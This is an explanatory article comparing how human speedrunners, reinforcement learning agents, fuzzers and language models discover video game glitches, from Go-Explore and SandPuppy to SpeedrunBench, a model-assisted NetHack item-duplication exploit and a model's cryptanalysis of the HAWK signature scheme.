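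The rules for ending an attempt can also keep agents from finding exploits. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, three well-known Atari agents, DQN, Rainbow and IQN, were trained on episodes that ended as soon as the agent lost a life. This would rule out the enemy loop in *Q\*bert*, because the episode would end before the agent earned back the life it gives up. In a milder version of the rule, the game continues but the learning algorithm treats the lost life as the end of the episode. After a comparison on three games, *Beyond The Rainbow* advises against comparing scores from agents trained with and without information about lost lives.

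Agents built for testing often stop at a crash. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents TITAN, a system for testing online role-playing games. When TITAN finds a crash, it reports it and ends the attempt. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) explains that Buddy, Riot Games' testing agent, closes its session after reporting a crash or another bug that blocks progress.

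A studio loses little by this, since it will want to fix the crash anyway. But for speedrunners, a crash can be the start of a glitch, as it was in *The Lost Levels*. Cook and colleagues add that a glitch can be valuable to speedrunners but harmless from a studio's point of view. A testing agent might then have no reason to report it.

### Three prototypes

Cook and colleagues tried to remove some of these obstacles. They used PICO-8, a game engine with deliberate limits that imitate an old console, because the code of its games is open. They targeted the spike jump, a trick in *Celeste Tech Training*, a game that teaches speedrunning techniques. Spikes in this game kill the character only if it is moving toward them. A player can therefore jump up through the spikes from below, touch the floor to regain a mid-air dash, and jump off again to cross the gap.

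The researchers first built an agent's controls into the game itself. Their virtual controller could perform a preprogrammed spike jump, but they couldn't create working save states. Code inside the game can copy most of the game's memory, but it can't reach the part that records which point in its code the program has reached.

They then moved the agent outside the game and used Celia, a tool for making TASes of PICO-8 games. Their script reset the game to a level designed for practicing the spike jump, played a random list of inputs and scored the result. It added inputs only on every fifth frame. The script rediscovered the spike jump after a short series of runs.

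A third system, written in Python, used Celia to move a game forward and back one frame at a time. It could look for new situations without changing the game's code. The researchers ran it on three other PICO-8 games, generating and playing random input files in each, but report no new glitches.

The success with the spike jump supports the idea that agents sometimes miss a glitch because of their set-up. The script didn't learn anything, and random inputs were enough once it could play the game and restart it at will. But the spike jump is a short trick that works even with coarse timing, and the researchers started each attempt at a place where the jump would help, so the result is little evidence about glitches that need long preparation.

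Cook and colleagues also warn that rediscovering a known glitch is different from hunting for new ones. A program that searched the same level for another way across would probably keep finding the spike jump. Banning the trick is hard because a player can perform it with different timings or add irrelevant inputs. The two-meter rule in the hockey study had a similar problem. Cook and colleagues suggest rewarding only solutions faster than the known one, or building levels that nobody knows how to finish.

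### How much play is behind each discovery?

An agent that trains on one game for 1.2 billion frames gets about 231 days of nonstop play. The 5.4 million runs on speedrun.com would total more than that even if each had lasted only four seconds.

However, those runs are spread over many games. *Celeste*, a platform game with a large speedrunning community, had 6,233 verified runs in its "any percent" category when Cook and colleagues wrote. Those runs would have to average about 53 minutes each to match the agent's 231 days, so one agent may play about as much as all the submitted runs in a single category. But players submit only a small part of what they play. The total leaves out practice, abandoned attempts and everyone who, like LuigiSidekick, was just playing for fun.

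Some agents have had far more practice than any person could. *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans* (Madan, 2020) cites AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, whose agents each experienced up to 200 years of play during training. If the amount of play were all that mattered, such agents should have found more glitches than people have.

The variety of players probably matters more. Suppose each of a million players has a one-in-a-million chance of stumbling on a particular glitch, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

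1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent.

A single agent as good as each of these players would almost certainly miss the glitch. Someone who compared that agent with "human players" as a group might conclude that people were much better at finding glitches, even though no individual was. Running a million copies of the agent would make the comparison fairer only if the copies behaved differently. The twenty hockey agents trained without a penalty for repetition settled on only two strategies.

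Many failed searches also go unreported, which makes it hard to estimate how often players or agents succeed. We know about threecreepio's months of failed attempts largely because his team eventually succeeded, and many other players must have given up without telling anyone. Researchers seldom publish an agent's failure to find a known glitch.

The choice of human player can also make the agent look better by comparison. In an influential Atari study by Mnih and colleagues, a professional games tester scored 20,182 points in *Seaquest*. Madan points out that the world record on a community site was 276,510, and that a tool-assisted player had reached the maximum of 999,999. The same tester apparently played every game in the study and was probably not an expert in any of them.

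Madan proposes comparing agents with tool-assisted players instead. An agent can time its actions more precisely than a person playing live, but frame-by-frame tools would cancel that advantage, so the comparison would depend more on strategy. Tool-assisted players also use save states and watch the game's memory, so a fair test of glitch hunting would have to give the agent these tools too.

### Testing people and agents on the same bugs

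A few researchers have had people and agents play the same games. Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019), in *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*, built three small grid-based puzzle games and planted 45 bugs by altering the rules. One kind of bug let a character walk through what looked like a wall. Fifteen people with different levels of gaming and testing experience produced 427 recordings of play.

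The researchers gave their agents goals in two ways. Some agents followed every route in a diagram of how the game should progress, with an unusual action added along the way, such as attacking a key or walking into a wall. Others had goals that a program inferred from the human recordings and then applied to different levels. Both kinds kept a record of what they had already tested, so they could earn a reward for trying a wall once but not for hitting it repeatedly.

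One set of agents used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible moves in a simulation before choosing each one. The researchers ran these agents five times and, as with the people, counted every bug that at least one run had found:

| Who tested | 6 × 7 grid | 8 × 9 grid | 10 × 11 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, combined | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Agents with goals inferred from people, five runs combined | 100% | 90% | 90% |
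| Agents with goals from the diagram, five runs combined | 100% | 76% | 80% |

When each side's results were pooled, the agents that learned from people did about as well as the people, while the other agents did worse in the larger games. Another set of agents, using RL instead of tree search and goals from the diagram, found more bugs than most of the individual testers, but fewer than the testers combined in two of the three games. Ariyurek and colleagues observed that different people took different paths and found different bugs.

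A follow-up, *Enhancing the Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for Video Game Testing* (2020), gives a rough measure of this effect. In one game, people together found 90 percent of the bugs, but individuals found only about half as many. If each person independently found 45 percent, four people would together find about 91 percent. The basic tree-search agents found at most 44 percent, and at most 40 percent with more computing time. All but one version of the agents that imitated human testers found every bug.

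The 2019 study also shows a difference in how people and agents respond to a discovery. The human testers missed some fake walls because nobody checked every wall, but a tree-search agent sometimes ran into one by chance. When the testers found a wall they could pass through, they tried carrying other objects through it. The agents that learned from recordings of the testers tried this at any wall, whether or not they could pass through it. Mugg found several glitches by following up odd results, as the testers did.

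### Do the instructions explain the results?

In a more recent test, the agents did much better than the people. Wang and colleagues compared TITAN, which uses a large language model, with three professional testers on tasks from two commercial online games. The tasks contained bugs the developers already knew about. In the first game, TITAN found nine bugs, while the human testers found two. Wuji, the earlier RL system, found five, as did a simpler agent that used the same language model. The paper says there were nine bugs in all, but its percentages fit a total of eleven. For the second game, its tables consistently list six bugs for TITAN, but they list three for the human testers in one place and one in another.

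The testers were experienced but new to these games, and they focused on finishing the tasks efficiently. They completed every task, but in the first game they saw only about 27 percent of the situations the researchers counted, compared with 72 percent for TITAN. In one task, the player had to defeat six characters, but the game sometimes moved on after five. TITAN detected this bug, which the testers missed. A glitch hunter would have played quite differently, so the result mainly shows that people trying to finish a task overlook bugs.

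The same is true of agents. Tufano and colleagues marked four places in *Ms. Pac-Man* to stand in for spots where the game slows down. An agent trained only to play well visited all four in an average of 25 out of 1,000 games, and an agent that moved at random did so in one. When the researchers added a reward of 50 points for each marked place, an agent with the same learning method as the first visited all four in 879 games.

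This is strong evidence that an agent's reward affects which bugs it encounters. It doesn't show that the agent can find unknown bugs, because it had earned rewards at those same four places during training. The study had no human testers. In *SuperTuxKart*, where the researchers planted nothing, the agent with the extra reward found 173 slow places, compared with 33 for the one that only raced. But the researchers gave no reward for slow places far from the track, because real players were unlikely to go there. Speedrunners often look for glitches in such places.

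Newer benchmarks measure how many bugs agents find but don't include human players for comparison. *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested language models on 124 bugs in 30 games. The best model found about 35 percent when it could only play the games. An agent had reported the bugs while the games were being developed, and three professional testers then checked its reports. Bugs that the agent didn't report could not be included, so the benchmark may leave out the kind of bug that agents are worst at finding.

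Maniar and Banatt's November 2026 test used an unpublished role-playing game with 48 planted bugs. Two models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 (about 65 percent) without seeing the game's code. GPT-6 Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted. The agents mostly used commands such as "talk to this character" or "go to this place", and the software handled the details. These commands make long quests manageable but don't allow frame-perfect inputs.

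People and agents may also be good at finding different kinds of bugs, so a single percentage may not capture the whole gap. *PROBE* (2026) compares bugs that AI coding agents found in ordinary software with bugs that human maintainers fixed. About 11 percent of the human-fixed bugs appeared only in a specific environment, compared with 5 percent of the agent-found bugs. Someone had to look at the output to spot 3.8 percent of the human-fixed bugs and 0.7 percent of the agent-found ones. These differences could reflect the agents' working conditions as well as their abilities.

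None of these game tests included a glitch as deep as the one in *The Lost Levels*. They show that agents can match or beat individual testers on bugs that take a few unusual actions, so part of the apparent gap comes from comparing one agent with a whole community. A fair test for deep glitches would give a varied group of agents and a group of people the original game, the same tools and the same amount of time, with every button available on every frame. Cook and colleagues have proposed glitch-hunting competitions in which agents would have a fixed time to find a set of known glitches, or researchers would offer a bounty for new ways past a particular obstacle.

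## How much deeper does search go with save states and memory access?

A program with save states can return to any point it has reached, but it has to choose which points to keep. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues built a program around that choice in *Go-Explore* (2019) and tested it on two Atari games in which most earlier agents had scored little or nothing. *Nature* published an updated version of the work in 2021.

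In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores a maze of rooms, and rewards can be hundreds of exact actions apart. *Pitfall* has only 32 rewards in 255 rooms, and many actions subtract a few points. Emulator access alone does not solve such games. UCT, a well-known method that tries out moves in the emulator before choosing one, scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge* because there were too many situations to explore.

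Agents rewarded for novelty did better in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but Ecoffet and colleagues suspected two weaknesses. An agent that leaves one half-explored maze for another may never go back, because it has already used up the novelty rewards along the way. These agents also explore by making random changes to their learned behavior. The longer and more exact the route to a promising place, the more likely a random change is to stop the agent from reaching it again.

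### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached, which the researchers call cells. At first the archive contains only the start of the game. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells it has rarely visited.
2. Load the save state stored with that cell.
3. Play at random for 100 decisions, each lasting four frames. With 95 percent probability, a decision repeats the previous one, so the character tends to keep doing the same thing for a while.
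4. Add any new cells to the archive, each with a save state, the inputs that led there, the score and the length of the route.
5. If the play reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score by a shorter route, replace the old entry.

In the basic version for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a cell's chance of being chosen is roughly proportional to

1 + 0.1/√(*c* + 0.001) + 0.3/√(*s* + 0.001),

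where *c* is the number of times the program has chosen the cell and *s* the number of times it has seen it. A cell that the program has seen once and never chosen scores about 4.5, and a very familiar one just over 1. No score ever falls to zero, so the program can always return to an old stepping stone.

Each burst of random play lasts less than seven seconds, and the program keeps only what goes into the archive. The result is a list of inputs, much like a TAS. In a second phase, the researchers trained a neural network to match or beat the best lists despite sticky actions and a random delay at the start.

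The second phase would probably eliminate many deep glitches. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to cross a busy highway. If the traffic is identical every time, the first phase will eventually find a way to run between the cars, but no agent could learn to do that reliably in changing traffic. Similarly, the first phase could find a glitch that takes a long series of frame-perfect inputs, but an agent couldn't learn to repeat it reliably under varying conditions.

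### What the cells leave out

The basic version uses the screen image to determine whether two situations are the same. It turns the image gray, shrinks it to 11 by 8 blocks and reduces each block's brightness to one of 8 levels. If two moments produce the same 88 numbers, they belong to the same cell.

This merges states that differ only in memory, such as a timer or an unused byte. It also merges some states that look different, because each block is the average of about 380 pixels in the original picture. A fireball could move one pixel without changing any of the 88 numbers, but in *The Lost Levels* a one-pixel error sends the processor to the wrong address.

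The rule for replacing entries adds to the problem. The first overflow in the *Lost Levels* glitch can leave the screen and the score unchanged, so the program would discard the resulting state if it already had a shorter route to the same cell.

*Pitfall* shows that merging can stop a search even when no glitch is involved. Some of its rooms contain the same objects but lie in different parts of the map, so the player may need to go left in one and right in another. With the basic cells, Go-Explore reached about 22 rooms and found no reward. It discovered most of its cells in the first 500 million frames and very few after that.

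The researchers then tried 16 levels of brightness instead of 8. The program reached up to 30 rooms and kept finding new cells, but the runs used up all 50 gigabytes of the machines' memory before it found a reward.

### The treasure room curse

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, 57 of 100 runs with the basic cells completed the first level within 1.2 billion frames. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring list of inputs exploited a little-known bug called the treasure room curse. The game normally moves the player out of the treasure room, the last room of a level, after a short time. A specific sequence of actions keeps the player there indefinitely, while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing.

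The bug comes at the end of a long path, and the successful runs took an average of 640 million frames of search to complete the level. But the steps that lead to the treasure room are the same as in ordinary play, and they change the image on screen, so Go-Explore could save them one at a time. The bug itself can't require very exact timing, since random actions that changed at most every fourth frame triggered it in at least 51 runs. It also brings a reward almost immediately. It is therefore closer, by the four properties of depth, to a shallow exploit in a hard-to-reach place than to a deep glitch, although the researchers don't explain what causes it in memory.

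Ecoffet and colleagues didn't want the bug to inflate their scores, so they removed these lists before training the neural network. They kept only lists that had reached the highest level in the archive, because a player who triggers the bug can't leave the level. A speedrunner trying for the highest score would have kept the lists they removed.

### The value of a save state

The program didn't need save states, because the emulator is deterministic and the program could have returned to a cell by replaying the inputs from the start of the game. In an early summary of the project, *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) report that the program solved the first level 45 times faster by loading save states than it would have by replaying inputs.

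The advantage grows as the search gets further from the start. The 2019 paper gives estimates for a version of the program with extra knowledge of the game:

| Level completed | Frames with save states | Frames with replay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 million | 1.5 billion | 26 |
| 3 | 173 million | 12 billion | 69 |
| 7 | 432 million | 75 billion | 174 |
| 11 | 582 million | 151 billion | 259 |

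These savings are large, but the search depends on the archive to keep each completed stage. A program with an archive but no save states would be slow, while one that discarded its important save states would have to get through several stages in a single attempt.

### What extra knowledge added

For the version in the table, the researchers defined a cell by the character's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level and the rooms where the character had found the keys it was holding. They extracted all of this from the screen with simple hand-written rules. They could have read it from memory but wanted to avoid using information that a player can't see. The memory values were also sometimes inconsistent, because the game updates the room number and the position at different times as the character changes rooms.

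With these cells, Go-Explore completed the first level after an average of 57.6 million frames, about an eleventh of the 640 million it needed with the basic cells. This comparison understates the improvement because the 640 million figure leaves out the 43 runs that never completed the level. All 50 runs with the new cells completed at least seven levels.

In *Pitfall*, the researchers defined cells using only the character's position and the room number, which was enough to separate rooms that look alike. The program visited all 255 rooms, and its best lists of inputs averaged 70,264 points, whereas it earned no reward with the basic cells.

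The extra knowledge also made the program less likely to use the treasure room curse, and none of its highest-scoring lists used the bug. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this version strongly favored cells in the highest level it had reached, so it spent less time collecting gems in earlier levels. A description that helps a program finish the game can therefore make it less likely to exploit a glitch on the way.

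### Testing large 3D levels

Game studios can use the same method to check which parts of a level a player can reach. Lu, Georgescu and Verwey tried it on three test levels, the largest 1.5 kilometers on each side, in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (2022). They defined a cell by the character's position to within a meter. Sixteen agents shared one archive, and each returned to a saved position after every 128 steps of random action.

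The researchers also used the game's navigation mesh, a map of the surfaces on which computer-controlled characters can walk. In one setting, the program was more likely to restart near parts of the mesh that no agent had reached. The mesh also helped in the search for bugs, because a position far from it may be somewhere a player shouldn't be.

On the smallest level, the agents consistently found both bugs the researchers had planted. One let the character get on top of the outer wall and fall off the map, and the other let it enter a solid block. On the larger levels, the agents also reached areas outside the map that the researchers had not expected. A run on the largest level took about ten hours on a single machine.

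Lu and colleagues compared this with agents that use random network distillation, a curiosity-based method. One neural network learns to predict the output of another, fixed network for each situation, and the agent earns more reward where the prediction is poor, which usually means the situation is new. These agents did much worse on the larger levels. When they could restart from saved positions too, they explored faster than random play at first but had explored less by the end.

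An earlier study at Electronic Arts found the opposite. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 320 agents on a level that required climbing and series of jumps. For a place that agents had visited *N* times, the reward was

*R* = 0.5 × (1 − *N*/500),

so it fell to zero after 500 visits. The agents covered 90 percent of the level in about 24 hours. Random agents with the same rule for restarting reached only the easy areas.

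Differences in how the agents were restarted may explain part of this disagreement. The agents at Electronic Arts played for 3,000 steps, or one minute, before returning to a saved position, and a place counted as new only if it was more than five meters from any other. Lu and colleagues restarted their agents much more often and saved positions much closer together, so random play had less to accomplish each time and learned skill mattered less.

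Both studies recorded little besides the character's position. This works for bugs such as missing walls, which put the character somewhere unexpected. But if a player had to do something with no visible effect before crossing a wall, these archives would not record whether the player had done it.

### Choosing variables for a fuzzer

In a maze game, the same few lines of code handle every move. A fuzzer that looks only for new code soon runs nearly all of them and then gets no signal of whether the player is near the exit. IJON, a 2020 extension of the fuzzer AFL, lets a person add hints about what matters. According to RUB-SysSec's *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, the project's code page, a hint is usually one line added to the program. In the maze, that line reports the player's coordinates, and the fuzzer then keeps any input that reaches a new position.

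IJON's best-known demonstration was on a modified version of *Super Mario Bros.* Paliath, Trickel and colleagues, in *SandPuppy*, later compared it with plain AFL and with their own system, which chooses the variables automatically. In three runs per level, the fuzzers solved these numbers of levels at least once:

| Fuzzer | Who or what chose the variables | Levels solved, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
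| AFL | No variables chosen | 4 |
| AFL with IJON | People | 28 |
| SandPuppy | A program | 30 |

AFL had up to 200 hours per level, so lack of time was probably not its main problem. World 2-1 was impossible to finish normally because Mario couldn't use a spring in the modified game.

SandPuppy first runs a program for about an hour and records every value that each whole-number variable takes. It then sorts the variables by how they behave. For example, a variable that counts up to a different number in each run is worth tracking, and so are two variables that change together, such as Mario's horizontal and vertical positions. For such a pair, the fuzzer can look for the highest value of one at each value of the other. SandPuppy found every variable chosen by hand for IJON.

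SandPuppy's rules would probably exclude the byte that matters most in the *Lost Levels* glitch. It ignores any variable whose only values are zero and one other number, treating it as a yes-or-no value if that number is 1 and as a constant otherwise. The byte, at address $15, would fit this rule if the first overflow were the only change SandPuppy detected there.

Language models can also choose the variables. In *AIJon*, Vadayath, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to write IJON-style hints for *Super Mario Bros.* With these hints, the fuzzer solved 18 of 28 levels, the same 18 it solved with human-written hints. It took about the same time on average, but individual levels took from about a third as long to more than four times as long.

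The hints were less useful for finding bugs in ordinary software. Compared with an updated version of AFL, they helped the fuzzer trigger 16 known bugs sooner but delayed 18 others. Hints written by human experts gave similar results. Even hints that describe progress well can keep a search in the wrong place. In one case, the fuzzer reached the faulty code about 4 million times before triggering the bug, then returned roughly 60 million more times because the hints still rewarded it.

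### Faster restarts

*Nyx-Net* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on speed rather than the choice of variables. Its fuzzer runs a program inside a simulated computer, plays part of an input, takes a snapshot of the whole machine and tries many continuations from there. To go back, it restores only the parts of memory that have changed, which takes far less time than copying everything.

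On most *Super Mario Bros.* levels, Nyx-Net was about 10 to 30 times faster than AFL with IJON. With many copies running in parallel, it solved some levels in less time than a perfect player would need to finish them. It also used a glitch to finish a level that IJON's creators had thought impossible. This is good evidence that faster search can find glitches that slower search misses, at least when the glitch helps Mario get past an obstacle soon after it happens.

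### Nintendo games as a test of search

The software-testing company Antithesis has used a similar approach on whole games. It says its system can finish *Super Mario Bros.* in about 45 minutes on a 2018 workstation processor. Its engineers gave the system three values from memory: Mario's horizontal position, his vertical position and the level. The system also reached the Minus World, where players set up the 2026 glitch. The company doesn't report trying to continue toward ACE, and those three values would not have shown whether the enemies there were in the right slots.

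The engineers had to give the system much more help with *The Legend of Zelda*. They tracked Link's position in small regions of each screen, whether he had bombs, and the damage he had done to enemies. They also set 25 sub-goals, such as finding particular items, and fixed the order of the dungeons because there were thousands of possible orders. Antithesis reports that the system then finished the game and, without being told to look for bugs, found several glitches that speedrunners use, including a way to move through blocks.

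In *Metroid*, the player must fire five missiles to open a certain door, but the system kept using up its missiles before it got there. A cell for every combination of position and number of missiles would have been too many to explore, so the engineers kept one state for each position and made the system prefer states with more missiles, other things being equal. According to Antithesis, this got the system past the door at once, and it went on to finish the game. Even before this change, the system had used glitches to get past the door. It could also go through walls and leave the map almost at will.

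A longer description isn't always better. For the space shooter *Gradius*, the engineers first told the system about weapons, upgrades, the ship's position and much else, but later found that three bytes were enough. These show whether a one-player game has started, whether it is paused and whether the ship is being destroyed. The screen scrolls by itself, so a ship that stays alive eventually reaches the end. Antithesis reports that the system finished the game with only this information, flying through some walls as it did.

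### Searching a few seconds completely

TAS makers also use brute force, in which a program tries every allowed input for a short section, but the number of possibilities makes this difficult. *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals*, a thread on TASVideos, points out that even 30 frames with a single button would take a billion tries (2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion).

The thread's answer is to leave out inputs that make little sense, such as pressing and releasing a button over and over when Mario only needs to run right. If the player may press the button at most once and hold it for any length of time, there are only

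30 × 31/2 + 1 = 466

possibilities. A person who knows roughly what the solution looks like can thus make the search more than two million times smaller. But if the glitch needs the strange inputs that the person has left out, the search can't find it.

Programs for *Super Mario 64* work on the same principle. Users of *sm64 bruteforcers*, a collection of such programs, write the starting state and search settings in a configuration file. Choosing the starting state and settings can take a lot of work. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Tool-Assisted Speedrunning Reveals The Inner-Life Of Video Games* describes a player who reads values such as Mario's coordinates from the game's memory and keeps over 20 spreadsheets of calculations, including the flight paths of enemies. A person decides where to start and what to aim for, and the computer then searches for the exact inputs.

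Brute force would work well on the last step of the *Lost Levels* glitch. Suppose someone made a save state just before the damage, with the glitched enemy and both fireballs in place. A program that tried 100 button combinations per second would need about 11 minutes to test all 65,536. It wouldn't matter that wrong combinations give no sign of being close. But someone would still have to get the game into that state first, and know it was worth saving.

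### More computation or a better description?

Faster search helped in several of these cases. Save states made Go-Explore's search dozens or hundreds of times more efficient, and Nyx-Net may have found its glitch because of its speed. When the researchers stopped Go-Explore in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it was still finding new cells at a steady rate, so a longer run would probably have gone further.

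But more computation helped little when the program's description of the game left out something essential. Go-Explore had almost stopped finding new cells in *Pitfall* long before its runs ended, and plain AFL failed on most Mario levels after as much as 200 hours. Once people added a room number or Mario's coordinates, the same kind of random search progressed rapidly. Much of the extra depth came from telling the program which differences between game states to remember.

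Those differences were nearly always in things that matter in ordinary play, such as position, level and equipment. This helps explain which glitches the programs found. A character who goes through a wall or leaves the map reaches a new position, so the program saves the result and continues from there. None of these searches found a glitch like the one in *The Lost Levels*, where the first steps change only data that the description leaves out.

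A suitable description of that glitch might be as simple as the game's count of enemy slots, which normally stops by 5 but reaches 6 with the first overflow and goes higher with the second. A fuzzer that tried to maximize this count would save the first overflow as a new record, even though nothing had changed on the screen. SandPuppy already tries to maximize variables it recognizes as counters, so it might do this even if nobody knew about the bug, provided it had a version of the game's code it could analyze. It would still have to produce the Koopa, the fireballs and the correct button inputs, and the count would not guide it to those.

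## Do language models find deep glitches, and does reading the code help?

Go-Explore, SandPuppy and similar programs keep only the differences between game states that a person or a fixed rule has marked as important. A language model can also draw on its training text, which probably includes glitch guides and programming manuals, and it can write out a plan before it tries anything. So far, models that play games or edit lists of inputs have mostly improved ordinary play. But in August 2026, a model searching one game's code for bugs found, within a few hours, a way to duplicate items.

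### Editing a run without seeing it

Fujinuma and colleagues built SpeedrunBench to measure how quickly language models can finish a game or a section of one. It has ten games, and three of the famous ones have a lesser-known open-source counterpart, such as *SuperTux* for *Super Mario Bros.* The agents work in three settings:

| Setting | What the agent starts with | What it submits | What it gets back |
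|---|---|---|---|
| Online | The current screen | The next action, or a few | The next screen |
| Offline, seeded | A working list of inputs | An edited version of the whole list | The frame at which the run reached the goal, or a failure |
| Offline, from scratch | No working list | A whole list | The same |

In the offline settings, the agent never sees the game. It submits a list of inputs, one for each frame, and the software plays them and returns the result. The agent then edits the list and tries again, usually for 200 turns, and keeps the fastest version. A TAS author does similar work but can also stop at any frame, look at the screen and read the game's memory.

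Online play was slow. In *Pokémon Blue*, Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames, or about 44 minutes, to reach the first gym badge. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140, while Kimi K3 got stuck before the badge. The record comes from a category that bans glitches, so glitches don't explain the difference. Opus 5 lost much of its time because it twice ran out of Pokémon able to fight, which sends the player back to an earlier place.

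The researchers then gave several models Opus 5's run to edit. Kimi K3 shortened it the most, by 24.4 percent, largely by avoiding the second of these defeats. The edited run takes about 121,000 frames, still three times the record.

Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that a model given a working run improves it locally and keeps its route. On the first level of *SuperTux*, eleven models started from the same 9,498-frame run, and the best of them cut it to 8,412. When the same models had to build a run from scratch, three never reached the exit. The other eight finished in 1,844 to 2,405 frames, so even the slowest was more than three times as fast as the best edited run.

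The task itself probably encourages this, because the effect of each input depends on all the earlier ones. If an edit makes the character reach an enemy ten frames sooner, the enemy may be somewhere else, and the next hundred inputs may no longer work. A new route therefore usually requires rewriting everything after the change. Until the rewritten list works all the way to the goal, the agent sees only failures, however promising the route is.

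The models gained little from runs that people had already optimized. GPT-5.6 Sol started from an 18,834-frame TAS of the whole of *Super Mario Bros.* and saved three frames in 200 turns. The run dates from 2003 and TASVideos has since replaced it, so larger savings were probably available. In another experiment, an agent merged two near-optimal runs and beat the faster one by 26 frames. It could combine the best parts of both, which left more room for improvement than making small changes to one.

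### More trials

An agent that runs one trial per turn can test about 200 lists, while HappyLee's *Lost Levels* entry records more than 70,000 returns to a save state.

Agents did much better when they were allowed up to 200 trials per turn. On the first level of *Super Mario Land*, GLM 5.2 came close to the human record of 37.6 seconds. In the basic setting, an agent that started from scratch had stopped improving at 3,599 frames, or about a minute. On the *SuperTux* level, agents with the larger allowance cut the deaths in a person's recording from 13 to 2.

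Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that the number of trials matters more than the choice of model, though they tested only a few models on two short levels. Their finding is still a reason not to treat the three frames saved in *Super Mario Bros.* as the limit of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

### What the finishing frame leaves out

SpeedrunBench measures speed rather than glitch discovery and reports no new glitch. The offline agents could change which buttons they pressed on every frame, an advantage over many earlier agents, but their feedback would not have guided them to a deep glitch.

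In *The Lost Levels*, for example, if the setup for the first overflow took any time, an edit that caused the overflow would only make the run slower, so the agent would discard it. If the second overflow crashed the game, the agent would get the same failure result as if Mario had fallen into a pit.

In famous games, it is also hard to tell whether a model discovered a glitch or remembered it. A model that performed a well-known Mario glitch might be repeating a guide from its training text. To look for such effects, Fujinuma and colleagues compared *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, an open-source game of the same kind. The best improvement fell from 24.4 percent in *Pokémon* to 5.9 percent in *Tuxemon*, where four of the eleven models never reached the first gym. The models' ranking also changed. Inkling-Small, for example, came last in *Pokémon* and third in *Tuxemon*.

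The researchers infer that models benefit from having read about popular games. But some of the difference in results may come from how much waste each starting run contained. The *Pokémon* run included two defeats that an agent could remove, while the *Tuxemon* run followed a prepared script.

### Duplicating items in *NetHack*

*NetHack* is a dungeon exploration game with public source code. It is turn-based, so players can take as long as they need over each keypress. In *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, Thacker describes how GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue helped him get the highest score on a public server's leaderboard for *NetHack* 5.0.

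Thacker got the idea from Demo, an expert who has won *NetHack* and its variants around 300 times. Nearly every year, Demo entered a tournament with a run that showed off the bugs he had found since the previous tournament. Thacker wanted to do the same but writes that he isn't nearly as good at finding deep flaws in code. So he used the model to look for them, and within a few hours it had found a way to crash the game.

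The crash came from the code that handles resizing the game's window. Given an extremely large size, the game allocated too little memory and then wrote outside it. This crash was much more useful than most, which happen only during specific actions, because a player could trigger it at any moment, including halfway through a save.

*NetHack* stores each dungeon level separately from its record of the character, and that made it possible to copy items:

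1. The player drops an item and leaves the level.
2. The game saves the level, with the item on the floor. It has not yet updated the record of what the character is carrying.
3. The player crashes the game at this point.
4. The recovery process combines the new copy of the level with the old record of the character.

The item is now both on the floor and in the character's possession. The player can repeat this with the most valuable items in the game, including wands that grant wishes.

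Thacker reproduced the whole chain on the public server. Other players noticed the flood of wishes and alerted the developers, who fixed the bug and later blocked a workaround before Thacker could duplicate the items that would have raised his score the most. He used his remaining wishes to get materials for hundreds of magic scrolls, then used the scrolls to summon large numbers of krakens, which he killed for experience. He finished with 29,926,212 points.

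Thacker chose the game, knew that a crash could be valuable, carried out the exploit and changed his plan after the fix. The model found the crash and, according to one of Thacker's captions, reported the complete chain, including the recovery step. About a year earlier, Demo, an expert, had already suspected the right place, asking whether the window's width and height could cause trouble in sensitive parts of the program. Thacker seems to treat this as a coincidence and doesn't mention giving the model Demo's question as a hint.

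This is a deep glitch, although it needs no long setup or exact timing. It depends on the order in which the game writes its files, which isn't visible on the screen. The crash also brings no reward until the player recovers the game. An agent limited to the game's own keys couldn't have found the glitch, because resizing the window is not a move in the game. A testing agent that stopped at the first crash would also have missed the duplication.

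Thacker used the glitch in a version of NetHack that was only about three months old, so the bug had not survived forty years of scrutiny. The NetHack DevTeam (2026) released that version, 5.0.0, on 2 May and warned players that a first version might contain bugs.

### Flaws that experts had missed

Cryptography provides evidence from a system that specialists had examined more carefully. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years and two rounds of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

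The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction of about 67 million times. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but they would have to double in size to regain their intended strength. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the HAWK team withdrew the method from consideration.

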